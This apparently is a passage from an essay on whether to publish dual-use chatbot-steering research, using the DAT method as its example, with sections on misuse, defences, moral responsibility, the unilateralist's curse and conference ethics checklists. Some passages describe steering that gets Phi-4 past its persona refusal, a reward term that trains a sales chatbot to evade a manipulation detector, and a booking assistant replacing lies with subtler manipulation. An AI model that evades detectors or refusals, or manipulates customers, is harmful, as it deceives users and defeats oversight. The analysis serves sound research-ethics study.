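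The attachment scored 1.04 on 100 concepts left out of its training, and a written instruction scored 1.06. Using both raised the score to 1.22.

Steering had a clearer advantage in long conversations. The researchers ran ten-turn conversations and specified the concept only once. In the first turn, the score for including the concept, again out of 2, was 1.55 with steering and 1.44 with an instruction. By the tenth turn, it had fallen to 0.69 with steering and 0.20 with the instruction, barely above the 0.16 of a model given neither. The instruction's effect weakened as the conversation grew longer, while the attachment continued to act on every token.

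However, an operator can repeat the instruction. When the researchers restated it in every turn, the score at turn ten was 1.27, well above that of steering alone, and adding steering raised it to 1.62. A scammer who runs a chatbot can easily insert the same hidden reminder before every reply. Steering therefore lasts longer than an instruction given once, but this advantage matters little to someone who controls the whole conversation.

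Steering can also get past a model's refusals. When the researchers told Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, to adopt an evil persona, it refused, and its answers scored 0 out of 100 for that persona. With steering at α = 2 and no instruction in the prompt, they scored 24.4. Steering therefore adds to what an instruction can do, but a misuser whose model refuses can often switch to another. Gemma-2-9B scored 99.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.7 when told to adopt the persona, without any steering.

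Neither comparison involves a reward, which limits what they can show about DAT. "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction to write, but a reward is most useful when nobody knows how to describe the successful behaviour, such as which remarks sell the most warranties. The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one instruction to argue with facts had about as much effect on real people as a trained reward model, whereas Liu and colleagues' trained model won over simulated people twice as often as the best untrained model.

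Together with the earlier factors, this suggests that few misusers would gain much from a paper like DAT's. People without technical skills can already steer a chatbot with written instructions. A large company or a government can collect real rewards from its users, but it probably employs people who could build the method without the paper. An organisation between these two is most likely to benefit, such as an aggressive sales firm with a few engineers, plenty of customers and no research department.

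### Software flaws and human weaknesses

People who favour publishing risky AI research often point to computer security, where researchers routinely disclose flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this usually works. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. In the invented example's terms, B is large and d is close to 1.

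On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature system designed to remain secure against future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient check that a message is authentic. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its researchers found the attack with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that this took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

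The next day, the designers withdrew HAWK from the process that NIST, the US standards institute, uses to choose new signature systems. They had first confirmed that the attack roughly halves the "block size" needed to recover an equivalent secret key (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker's work grows roughly exponentially with block size, so halving the block size reduces the work to about its square root.

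Almost every factor favoured publication. The danger was hidden, so warning people about it was valuable. Anthropic had involved the designers, who helped to verify the result. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that HAWK was still experimental. Withdrawing it removed the danger without requiring anyone to update a computer.

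Some security flaws are much harder to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was for each building to replace its whole master key system. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

A weakness in human behaviour can be harder still to remove. Criminals once faked the voice of a company's chief executive to obtain money over the telephone. The attack exploited people's useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising one another by voice. Warning people that any voice may be fake protects them but also makes them doubt genuine callers.

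Susceptibility to persuasion likewise cannot be patched without removing people's ability to learn from others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. People who ignored such claims would be safer from a manipulative chatbot, but they could not learn from a tutor either.

The comparison with software works better when a steering method targets another chatbot, as in Li and colleagues' red-teaming. If an attack succeeds, the developer can train the target to resist it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also update it for every user at once. These repairs are less reliable than software patches. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which adversaries keep finding new attacks. Developers of open-weight models also cannot make people install an update.

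HAWK also shows how AI can change what misusers would have without a publication. A model took 60 hours to find a weakness that years of expert review had missed. If models can invent attacks, they may also be able to invent steering methods, and people who can pay for the models would then depend less on publications. The same models can help less skilled people apply what they read, so the Goldilocks zone of people who can use a published method but couldn't invent it may shift towards the less skilled without shrinking.

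### Defences that a published method could support

A published steering method is most useful to defenders who need realistic examples of an attack, for instance for red-teaming. A consumer-protection agency could also train one chatbot to sell honestly and another to sell by any means, then compare a company's chatbot with both. With enough conversations from the two trained chatbots, researchers could train a detector for manipulative sales talk.

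Large technology companies could probably do all this without the paper, because they have their own AI researchers. Publication adds more for regulators, charities and universities that can apply a method but would not have developed it. The protection they provide may depend on whether the paper comes with usable code, which would also help less capable misusers.

Detectors have a particular weakness against a method that accepts any reward. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that misusers can train an attack to evade detection. They cite Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that they could study it. When the team used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, until the detector trained on many of them. With DAT, a swindler who has a copy of the detector need only put it into the reward:

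r = sales − μ × detector score

The constant μ sets how much the swindler values avoiding detection. The planner would then learn to sell in ways that the detector misses. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training, their booking assistant similarly replaced its lies with a less obvious tactic. Defenders can make evasion harder by keeping the detector private and limiting how often outsiders can test messages against it.

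A detector also needs access to the conversation. A company that hosts chatbots can run one on their output, but a scammer who runs an open-weight model on a private server will not install one. A detector on the customer's phone would have to read private messages, and it would sometimes flag honest salespeople.

The same method could train a chatbot that works for the customer. Its reward might be how well people understand an offer before they accept it, and it could practise against the manipulative salesman. It would have to reach people who do not expect to need it, and its reward would be as hard to measure as the tutor's.

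Other defences do not depend on how the chatbot works. A customer who can cancel a warranty within two weeks has some protection however the shop trained its salesman, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. Bengio and colleagues list several such measures against AI-generated fraud and manipulation, including media education, labels for synthetic content and legal liability, but they find little evidence of how well these work. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. If cancellation rights and payment delays are the best protection against manipulative chatbots, publishing a steering method will contribute little to defence, because lawmakers and banks can introduce these measures without it.

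## Is a researcher responsible for what others do with a published method?

Even if a published method helps misusers more than defenders, its author may not be to blame for the harm. Philosophers have discussed this question mostly with physics and biology in mind. Being "responsible" can mean having a duty to consider, before publication, how people might misuse the work, or it can mean deserving blame after someone has misused it. A researcher who took that duty seriously and published for good reasons may deserve no blame if someone later misuses the work.

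We can test each view on one case. An author publishes a general method, such as a way to train a chatbot towards any reward. The method has many good uses. The author has no particular victim in mind and will never meet most of the people who use it.

### Blaming only the user

The people who make a technology might share responsibility for its misuse with the people who use it. The simplest view, though, is that tools are neutral and only their users can do wrong. The researcher in van Miltenburg's survey who compared text generation to matches and hammers seems to have had something like this in mind. Part of this view is hard to dispute, since a technology cannot itself be the perpetrator of a misuse, as Hähnel notes in *Conceptualizing dual use*.

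In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner disputed the claim that tools are neutral. He argued that a design can settle a dispute within a community, sometimes without anyone planning it. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California, which suited large growers who could afford it, while many small growers went out of business. He also argued that some technologies are inherently political because they require a particular arrangement of power. An atomic bomb, for instance, requires a strict chain of command whoever owns it.

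By Winner's standard, a method that accepts any reward is not neutral, even though its author has not chosen a goal. It helps sellers and censors more than tutors, because sellers and censors can measure their success more easily. However, Winner did not accuse the designers of the tomato harvester of plotting against small farmers. If a tool favours some users, its maker has a reason to think about those users, but has not necessarily done anything wrong.

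Some scientists have denied that they need to think at all about how others will use their work. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) calls this view scientific isolationism. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin held that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for "politicians, engineers and technologists".

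Douglas replies that most of us think a company selling household cleaning chemicals should consider whether some buyers will make illegal drugs with them, even though the company does not intend this or make the drugs itself. Knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to exempt scientists from considering misuse has to explain why they are different.

One possible explanation is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Douglas replies that this value would have to outweigh almost any harm, which would imply that governments should fund hospitals and schools only as far as doing so advances science. Another is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. But a government deciding whether to allow arms sales to rebels in a civil war cannot predict much either, and few people would excuse it from trying. Douglas suggests that a rule of thumb may be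 enough for an assessment, such as expecting military use of research with obvious applications in warfare.

This is a convincing argument against ignoring misuse altogether. It gives a researcher a reason to think before publishing a general method, but not yet a reason to withhold anything.

### What an author should foresee

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control plagues of mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Their technique might have helped someone make a similar smallpox virus. Biologists and philosophers have discussed dual use largely through cases like this one. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid write that the problem arises for the researcher "because of the potential actions of others" (quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology). In *Ethical and philosophical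 consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* (2008), they conclude that scientists should be aware of such misuses and should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harm is great.

Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, argues that the mere possibility of misuse is not enough to make something dual-use, because almost anything could have some bad use. A technique for spraying bacteria on gypsy moths, for example, could also spray anthrax. Forge counts knowledge as dual-use if its main purpose is something other than weapons but there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce one. That risk depends on who has the ability and the wish to do so, and it changes with time and place. Forge also sees no point in restricting what is already widely available. Australia regulates the supply of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser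 that can be used in bombs, but any first-year chemistry student can learn how to make it.

Forge's definition covers only weapons, which is too narrow for a text generator. Flooding an election with false news can do serious damage without a weapon, and the size of the harm should matter more than how it comes about. The test fits the general method well if "serious harm" replaces "weapon". The researcher could then disregard far-fetched misuses, but not fraud, because plenty of people are able and willing to commit it.

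In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), Forge adds that scientists are responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as what they did foresee. A railway guard who forgets to check the doors is responsible for an accident in a way that a passenger is not, because checking is the guard's job. Forge thinks that scientists have a similar duty to look ahead, since their work affects people deeply. They cannot plead that research is always unpredictable, because they list the useful applications they expect when they apply for grants, and they could list harmful ones too.

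Forge argues that avoiding harm is a duty while doing good is only an ideal, so the good uses of a risky project can justify it only if they prevent harm. In Forge's view, if there is some risk that people will use the results for bad ends, scientists should not publish them openly, though they may tell trusted colleagues about them.

If this were applied to the general method, its use in detecting fraud would count in favour of publication, but its use in teaching fractions would hardly count at all. Few people would accept that, since knowledge is worth having for many reasons besides preventing harm. Forge also concedes that providing the means to harm is different from harming, and that a ban on providing the means needs a further argument. Forge's argument is about research that aims to produce better weapons, and research on the general method does not have that aim.

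### Harm as a side effect

The author does not want anyone to commit fraud. Many moral traditions hold that this matters, and the doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, gives four conditions:

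1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act, not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

In Uniacke's example, a car's brakes fail on a hill and the driver swerves to avoid several children on a crossing, knowing that the car will hit a man who has just stepped off the kerb. The driver does not intend to hit the man, because the plan would succeed just as well if the man escaped. Swerving is therefore permissible. Swerving towards him to spare a dog would not be permissible, because that fails the fourth condition.

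Publishing the general method easily meets the first three conditions. Publishing is not wrong in itself, the author does not intend any fraud, and building better tutors does not depend on fraud, since the author's plan would succeed completely even if every swindler ignored the paper. But almost every well-meaning researcher could say the same, so in practice the decision depends on the fourth.

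Thomas Douglas shows how one might apply such a condition in a chapter of the same book, using expected values. Suppose that a study of a flu virus has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected result is

0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500 lives

so the study should not go ahead if nothing else matters. If the chance of an attack were 2% instead of 5%, the expected result would be a gain of 500 lives. Since nobody can estimate such chances to within a few percentage points, the calculation often cannot settle a real case. It is harder still for a general method, whose author cannot even list all the uses. Douglas accepts that such values may be only an imperfect guide, and suggests treating them as a starting point from which people have to justify departures.

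Double effect does not free anyone from responsibility for side effects. Uniacke stresses that people must take a foreseen harm seriously, justify causing it, and achieve the good effect without the harm if they can. The driver should at least sound the horn. Likewise, a researcher who publishes a general method should not include a finished reward for high-pressure selling if a harmless example would make the same scientific point.

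Uniacke nevertheless thinks that dual use is not a typical case of double effect. The driver's car will almost certainly hit the man, and will do so directly. A researcher often cannot tell how likely misuse is, and it will happen only if somebody else decides to misuse the research.

### When another person acts in between

Uniacke uses two further cases to test whether the swindler's free choice makes the fraud entirely the swindler's responsibility. In the first, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. If you refuse, you can foresee the torture, but you have not given the Gestapo the means to carry it out. In the second, you take a job as a bartender. However careful you are, you will almost certainly at some point serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody.

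The bartender's case is closer to publishing a method, because the bartender supplies something that the wrongdoer uses. Uniacke proposes that I must take another person's harmful act into account, and can be called to account for it, if two things are true:

- I can reasonably foresee that someone will do it.
- My own act gives that person the means or the opportunity.

People who meet both conditions also have a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander has. They are not necessarily to blame, since they may have a justification or an excuse.

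Holding a careless researcher also responsible for misuse is more plausible than blaming only the final wrongdoer, which would excuse a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer shouting threats. A swindler remains fully guilty even if a careless researcher helped, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

A researcher who publishes a general method meets both conditions to some extent, because some misuse is foreseeable and the method is part of the means. But a swindler needs much else, so the method contributes less than a finished fraud chatbot would. The researcher also knows less than the bartender, who can see that a customer is drunk and refuse another glass. In this respect the researcher is more like a brewer, who knows that some customers will drink the beer and drive but can't tell which ones. We don't usually blame brewers for each accident, though we would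 blame one who advertised to people on their way to the car park.

### Leaving the assessment to someone else

Researchers who have to consider misuse might reasonably ask whether someone else could do it for them. People often divide moral tasks in this way. A lawyer argues for one client and relies on the court to reach a just verdict. A doctor does the best for the patient in the room, while other people decide how to share out the hospital's budget. Douglas considers whether scientists could likewise pursue knowledge and leave governments or expert bodies to assess its uses.

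This arrangement avoids having two sets of people assess the same work, and one body could assess a whole kind of research at once. It also gives the task to people who know about security and ethics. This would be particularly useful for general methods, because someone who knows how to train chatbots may know very little about insurance fraud or censorship.

Douglas finds that the division works only if the other side does its share, and that in 2014 it mostly did not. The committees that review research on people looked at how researchers treated participants, but not at what readers might do with the results. Most funders considered a project's benefits but not its potential misuse. Some AI conferences now ask authors about harmful uses, which returns part of the task to them.

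Douglas argues that even with good regulators, scientists should make at least a quick check where there is a clear and severe risk. Such cases are rare, so the checks would take little effort, and one of them might prevent a disaster. At most, then, a division of labour excuses scientists from assessing ordinary work, but not the work people worry about, which carries a clear and severe risk.

The general method falls between ordinary work and those cases. Fraud by chatbot is a clear risk, but a single fraud is far less severe than an engineered disease. If nobody else is assessing such methods, it could be fair to expect an author to spend an afternoon considering the risks, but not a year.

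### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers who have thought about misuse often conclude that holding back would be pointless, because another group will soon publish the same thing. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. If I do not publish this method, someone else soon will.
2. Misusers will therefore get it either way, and my publication makes no difference to the harm.
3. I am therefore not responsible for the harm.

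When a researcher withholds their work, someone else sometimes publishes an equivalent. Shevlane and Dafoe report that after OpenAI withheld its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version.

But such predictions can also be wrong, with serious consequences. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought German scientists were probably already working on a bomb. His disclosure set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount the case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

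A small group can also delay an entire field. In January 2012, scientists who were making bird flu spread more easily between mammals agreed to stop for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas uses this case against the second step of the argument as well. A delay of months or years may give people enough time to prepare defences or write new rules. Because later discoveries build on earlier ones, even a short delay may grow.

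Another problem with the second step is that it also applies to benefits. If another group would publish the general method next month, tutors would also get it then, so the author cannot take full credit for the good uses while disclaiming the bad ones. Publishing now brings both forward by a month, and the decision should depend on whether having the method a month earlier does more good than harm.

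The third step would be doubtful even if the first two were true. A bartender who serves a drunk driver is not excused just because the bar next door would have done the same. Uniacke's conditions depend on whether a person supplied the means, not on whether somebody else would have. Douglas adds that people may have a reason not to join a group that does wrong together, however little each member contributes. Many of us think this way about our own carbon emissions. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences could reply that a sacrifice that changes nothing is a waste. Facts about a particular method will not resolve this disagreement in moral theory.

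The disagreement matters less if researchers ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Suppose ten groups have found the same method, and each publishes it with the excuse that the others will publish anyway. Each is right, but only because the other nine are relying on the same excuse. If all ten held back, the method would stay unpublished, so a group that asks what all ten should do cannot use the other nine as its excuse.

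A researcher might well want the whole field to publish general methods because of their good uses, so the answer need not be secrecy. The answer can also take into account what misusers would discover by themselves, because researchers can change their own field's habits but not those discoveries.

This answer is weak because it treats a field as a single person. If one group is certain to publish whatever the others do, those who hold back lose the credit and prevent nothing. Asking what everyone should do is most useful when the groups are few and able to reach an agreement, as the bird flu scientists were, but thousands of people could publish a way to steer chatbots. For a researcher who has developed a general method, the replaceability argument is therefore some reason to think that holding back would prevent little harm, but a much weaker excuse for not considering the harm.

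### When the most optimistic researcher decides

A researcher also has reason for caution when several others could publish the same method. If each decides alone, the method becomes public as soon as one of them thinks it should. The result, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, is that harmful methods are published too often, even when everyone means well and nobody is biased.

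Suppose five groups have the same method, and publishing it would do slightly more harm than good, with a value of −1. Each group estimates this value with some error, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.8 and +0.2. The estimates average −1, the true value. The four groups with negative estimates hold back, but the fifth publishes the method, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

The idea comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders all thought it was worth less.

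In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of N people sees the true value V plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. The probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives these chances of publication:

| Groups deciding alone | Harmful method (V = −1) | Beneficial method (V = +1) |
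|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99% |

Adding more groups makes a harmful method much more likely to appear but makes less difference to a beneficial one, which was already likely to appear. Each group can therefore be stricter about what it publishes. If each of five groups published only when its estimate of the method's value was above 1, the chance that the harmful method appeared would fall from 58% to 11%, and the beneficial method would still appear 97% of the time.

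Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, raise their own threshold as in the calculation above, or hold a vote. A majority of five groups would approve the harmful method only about 3% of the time. If a real vote is impractical, each group can act on its estimate of how the others would vote.

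This changes how an author should regard the claim that others would publish anyway. If other groups already have the method and have not published it, they may have seen a danger that the author missed, or they may just be slow, so it is worth asking them. If no other group has the method, the author has less reason to fear the unilateralist's curse, but also less reason to think somebody else is about to publish.

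The model assumes that people's errors are independent, but researchers in one field often share the same hopes. If all five groups overestimate a method's benefits, a vote will not correct them. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who thought the work a bad idea may never have learned to do it, so a vote among those who can act is biased towards acting. The people who could publish a steering method mostly chose to work on steering. The customers who will talk to the resulting chatbots have no vote, although Bostrom and colleagues think there may be a moral case for including everyone affected.

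The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an internet forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that their principle would have improved history.

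They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia, where they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Scholars in past centuries may also have been too deferential to authority, in which case the curse pushed them towards a better balance. Scientists today win prizes for being first and original, so they have less need of that push.

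Incentives of this kind are a good reason for an author to consult others before publishing something that might do serious and permanent harm, but a weaker reason to let a majority veto a general method. A veto would also block work whose value only a few people have recognised, and the model assumes that everyone's judgement is equally good.

### Does generality weaken the duty or widen it?

A researcher who publishes a general method might argue that a duty to consider misuse requires some idea of what the misuse will be. Someone publishing a recipe for a poison can picture the victim, but the researcher cannot say who will misuse a way to raise any score, against whom or when.

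But not knowing who will misuse a method is different from not knowing whether anyone will. Suppose that 300 people use the method and that each has a 1% chance of being a swindler. The chance that at least one of them is a swindler is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

As a method gains uses and users, misuse becomes more likely, but any particular misuse becomes harder to predict. Similarly, a bartender can't tell which customer will drive drunk but can be almost sure that one eventually will. Being unable to predict the specific misuse is therefore a poor excuse for not thinking about misuse, and a general method has a wider range of uses to consider than a narrow one.

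However, predictable misuse isn't enough for blame. Swindlers predictably use arithmetic, and if that made its teachers blameworthy, nobody could teach anything. A general method differs from arithmetic in how much it adds to a particular kind of harm and how serious that harm is. Since it usually adds less to any one misuse than a purpose-built tool does, the researcher's duty covers more uses but is weaker for each.

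An author can identify the few kinds of misuse that would do the most damage, consider how much the method would help with each, and leave out material that would mainly help misusers, though they cannot warn a victim or check on every user.

A researcher who could not foresee a specific misuse at publication may learn of one later. If a stranger writes to ask how to adapt the method to sell worthless insurance to pensioners, the researcher now knows the user, the purpose and the likely victims. A researcher who then helps is more responsible for the harm than one who only published the method.

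## What do researchers say about misuse in ethics statements, and what are they asked to say?

Researchers can discuss how others might misuse a method in an ethics statement, the part of a paper that covers the work's possible harms and benefits. Machine-learning papers also call it a broader impact statement or an impact statement. Many researchers write one because a conference requires it, so what they say depends partly on what the conference asks.

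### From an impact statement to a checklist

NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, first required a statement from every author in 2020. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, both positive and negative, in a section that did not count towards the page limit. Those who did purely theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society.

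Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference gave mixed signals about whether a statement could lead to rejection. It promised in its FAQ not to reject a paper solely because of the statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author who described a serious misuse could not be sure that doing so wouldn't get the paper rejected.

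The separate statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, replaced it with a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), a study of all the 2020 statements, notes that nothing stopped authors from using the extra page for something else.

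The NeurIPS checklist for 2026 has sixteen questions, and the conference rejects any paper submitted without it. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS publishes these responses with accepted papers. Question 10 asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. In its guidance, NeurIPS asks authors to consider harm that could arise when the technology works as intended, gives wrong results, or is misused. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it.

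Question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist asks about safeguards, but only for data and models with a high risk of misuse. Researchers who publish a training method without a trained model could reasonably answer that it does not apply to them. Question 4 asks for enough information to reproduce the results, and its guidance says that a paper about a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce the algorithm. Researchers may therefore withhold their code, but they have to describe the algorithm well enough for readers to implement it.

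### The exemption for generic algorithms

One clause in the guidance for question 10 matters a great deal for reward-agnostic methods. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but it asks authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful application. For example, it says researchers who improve the quality of generative models might mention that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) for disinformation. But those who develop a "generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

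The clause does not define "direct", so authors have to work out its meaning from the examples. A better optimisation algorithm speeds up the training of deepfake models and weather forecasting models alike. A better image generator also has many uses, but forgers specifically need the realism it provides. This suggests that a path is direct when the improvement itself is something misusers particularly want.

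A method for steering chatbots could fall on either side of this line. Li and colleagues describe Dialogue Action Tokens (DAT) as a "generic" reinforcement-learning technique, which favours the exemption. DAT does nothing until somebody supplies a reward, and a swindler would also need customers and a way to collect their money. If each of these steps makes the path to misuse less direct, DAT is far removed from fraud. Li and colleagues could also object that they could never list every goal somebody might give it.

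The argument against the exemption is that DAT has a narrower purpose than optimising neural networks in general. It makes a chatbot better at reaching a goal that depends on how the other party responds, an ability a swindler could use. The scenarios in its main experiment included persuasion and negotiation. Misusing DAT also takes little more than a different reward, whereas someone with a new optimisation algorithm still has to design a deepfake model and find the data to train it.

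The case against exempting DAT is stronger, because a method that accepts any goal can still be made for one kind of activity. TD3+BC, the algorithm that trains DAT's planner, deserves the exemption, since its developers tested it on simulated robots and it has no special connection with conversation. Li and colleagues adapted it to steer what a chatbot says, which made it much easier to use for manipulation, even though it can still be given any goal.

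Other NeurIPS rules support this interpretation. In its handbook's code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) asks researchers to say whether their approach could facilitate deception that leads to harm such as theft or fraud, and whether it could influence political processes. The code makes no exception for generic methods. Its reading list includes the paper about the drug-design program that produced toxic molecules when its developers reversed the score.

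The handbook also lists a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method" as a concern clear enough that reviewers need not consult an ethics expert. Its other example of a clear concern is research on making autonomous weapons more lethal. If the discussion is missing, reviewers can ask for a revision or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. Authors who relied only on the checklist's exemption could therefore leave out a discussion that reviewers have instructions to look for.

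### ICML's stock sentence and the rules for language research

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires a separate impact statement, which does not count towards the page limit. For papers whose consequences are already well established in the field, authors may copy a statement supplied by ICML, which says that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

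That may be a fair summary for a paper on faster matrix multiplication, but if the paper described a method that can train a chatbot to sell worthless insurance, readers would learn only that the authors had decided not to discuss misuse. ICML encourages authors to consider whether their work needs a fuller statement, and reminds them that the statement will be visible if someone flags the paper for ethics review.

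For a fuller discussion, ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, and strongly encourages them to suggest ways of reducing those risks. But risks from general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may be outside the scope of the research, and authors need not address them comprehensively.

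This exception applies only if the method is general-purpose and the misuse is unforeseeable or speculative. Fraud by chatbot is neither unforeseeable nor speculative. The same page also points to the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that cause significant harm by deceptively manipulating people's decisions or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. The ban does not obviously cover a published method, but authors who have read the page can hardly say they did not foresee manipulation. Even where the exception applies, authors are excused only from a comprehensive discussion of misuse and still have to include a short one.

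ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for the main conferences in language research. Its checklist is largely based on the NeurIPS checklist of 2021. Authors fill it in, and in the paper itself they discuss the work's limitations and any potential positive or negative effects on society. EMNLP, one of these conferences, began publishing the answers in 2025 as an appendix to each accepted paper. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, ACL Rolling Review advises authors to be "extra careful" for this reason, and hopes that people will think harder about answers their colleagues can read.

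### What ethics reviewers can and cannot do

At both NeurIPS and ICML, reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper for ethical problems. A committee of ethics reviewers then comments on it. The committee cannot reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science is. At NeurIPS the authors can read the comments and reply. The reviewers' form has a category for deception and harassment, which would fit a chatbot that defrauds people. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication if it later finds a violation of the code.

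Both conferences want authors to be open about harm. Since 2021 NeurIPS has told its reviewers to reward, not punish, authors who admit possible negative effects. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) said that the line between ethical and unethical work is not always clear, so a paper should raise potential problems for open discussion. The guidelines also said that authors who identified a risk should discuss how to reduce it, whereas the 2026 checklist says only that they "could".

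Ethics review also comes too late to control what becomes public, because both conferences allow authors to post their papers online before the review is complete. If the chairs rejected a steering method on ethical grounds, the paper and its code might already have been available for months. Rejection would deny the authors a publication but would not stop swindlers from getting the method. Ethics review can therefore influence what authors write, and perhaps what they work on next, more than what misusers obtain.

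### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS made ethics statements compulsory for a single year, and Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers accepted that year. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, had 4,337 words on subjects including misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

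Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer to find papers whose authors declined to discuss impacts. They classed 185 papers as having opted out, although some were hard to judge. The opt-out rate varied greatly between subject areas.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
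| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Papers on theory and optimisation tended to discuss their possible uses least, even though such work is often general enough to serve many purposes. The conference had encouraged this by telling researchers that they could say the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or general. Even so, three quarters of the theory papers attempted one.

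Statements also focused more on benefits than on harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for four words and found an average per statement of 4.6 for "positive", 3.6 for "negative", 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of those synonyms.

Their word counts also indicate how seldom authors discussed deliberate misuse. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times in the collection, so at most 6% of the statements contained it. "Bias" and "biases" appeared 641 times and "privacy" 403 times. Authors could describe a fraud without calling it malicious, but the counts suggest that they thought more about systems that treat people unfairly or expose their data than about people who misuse a system that works.

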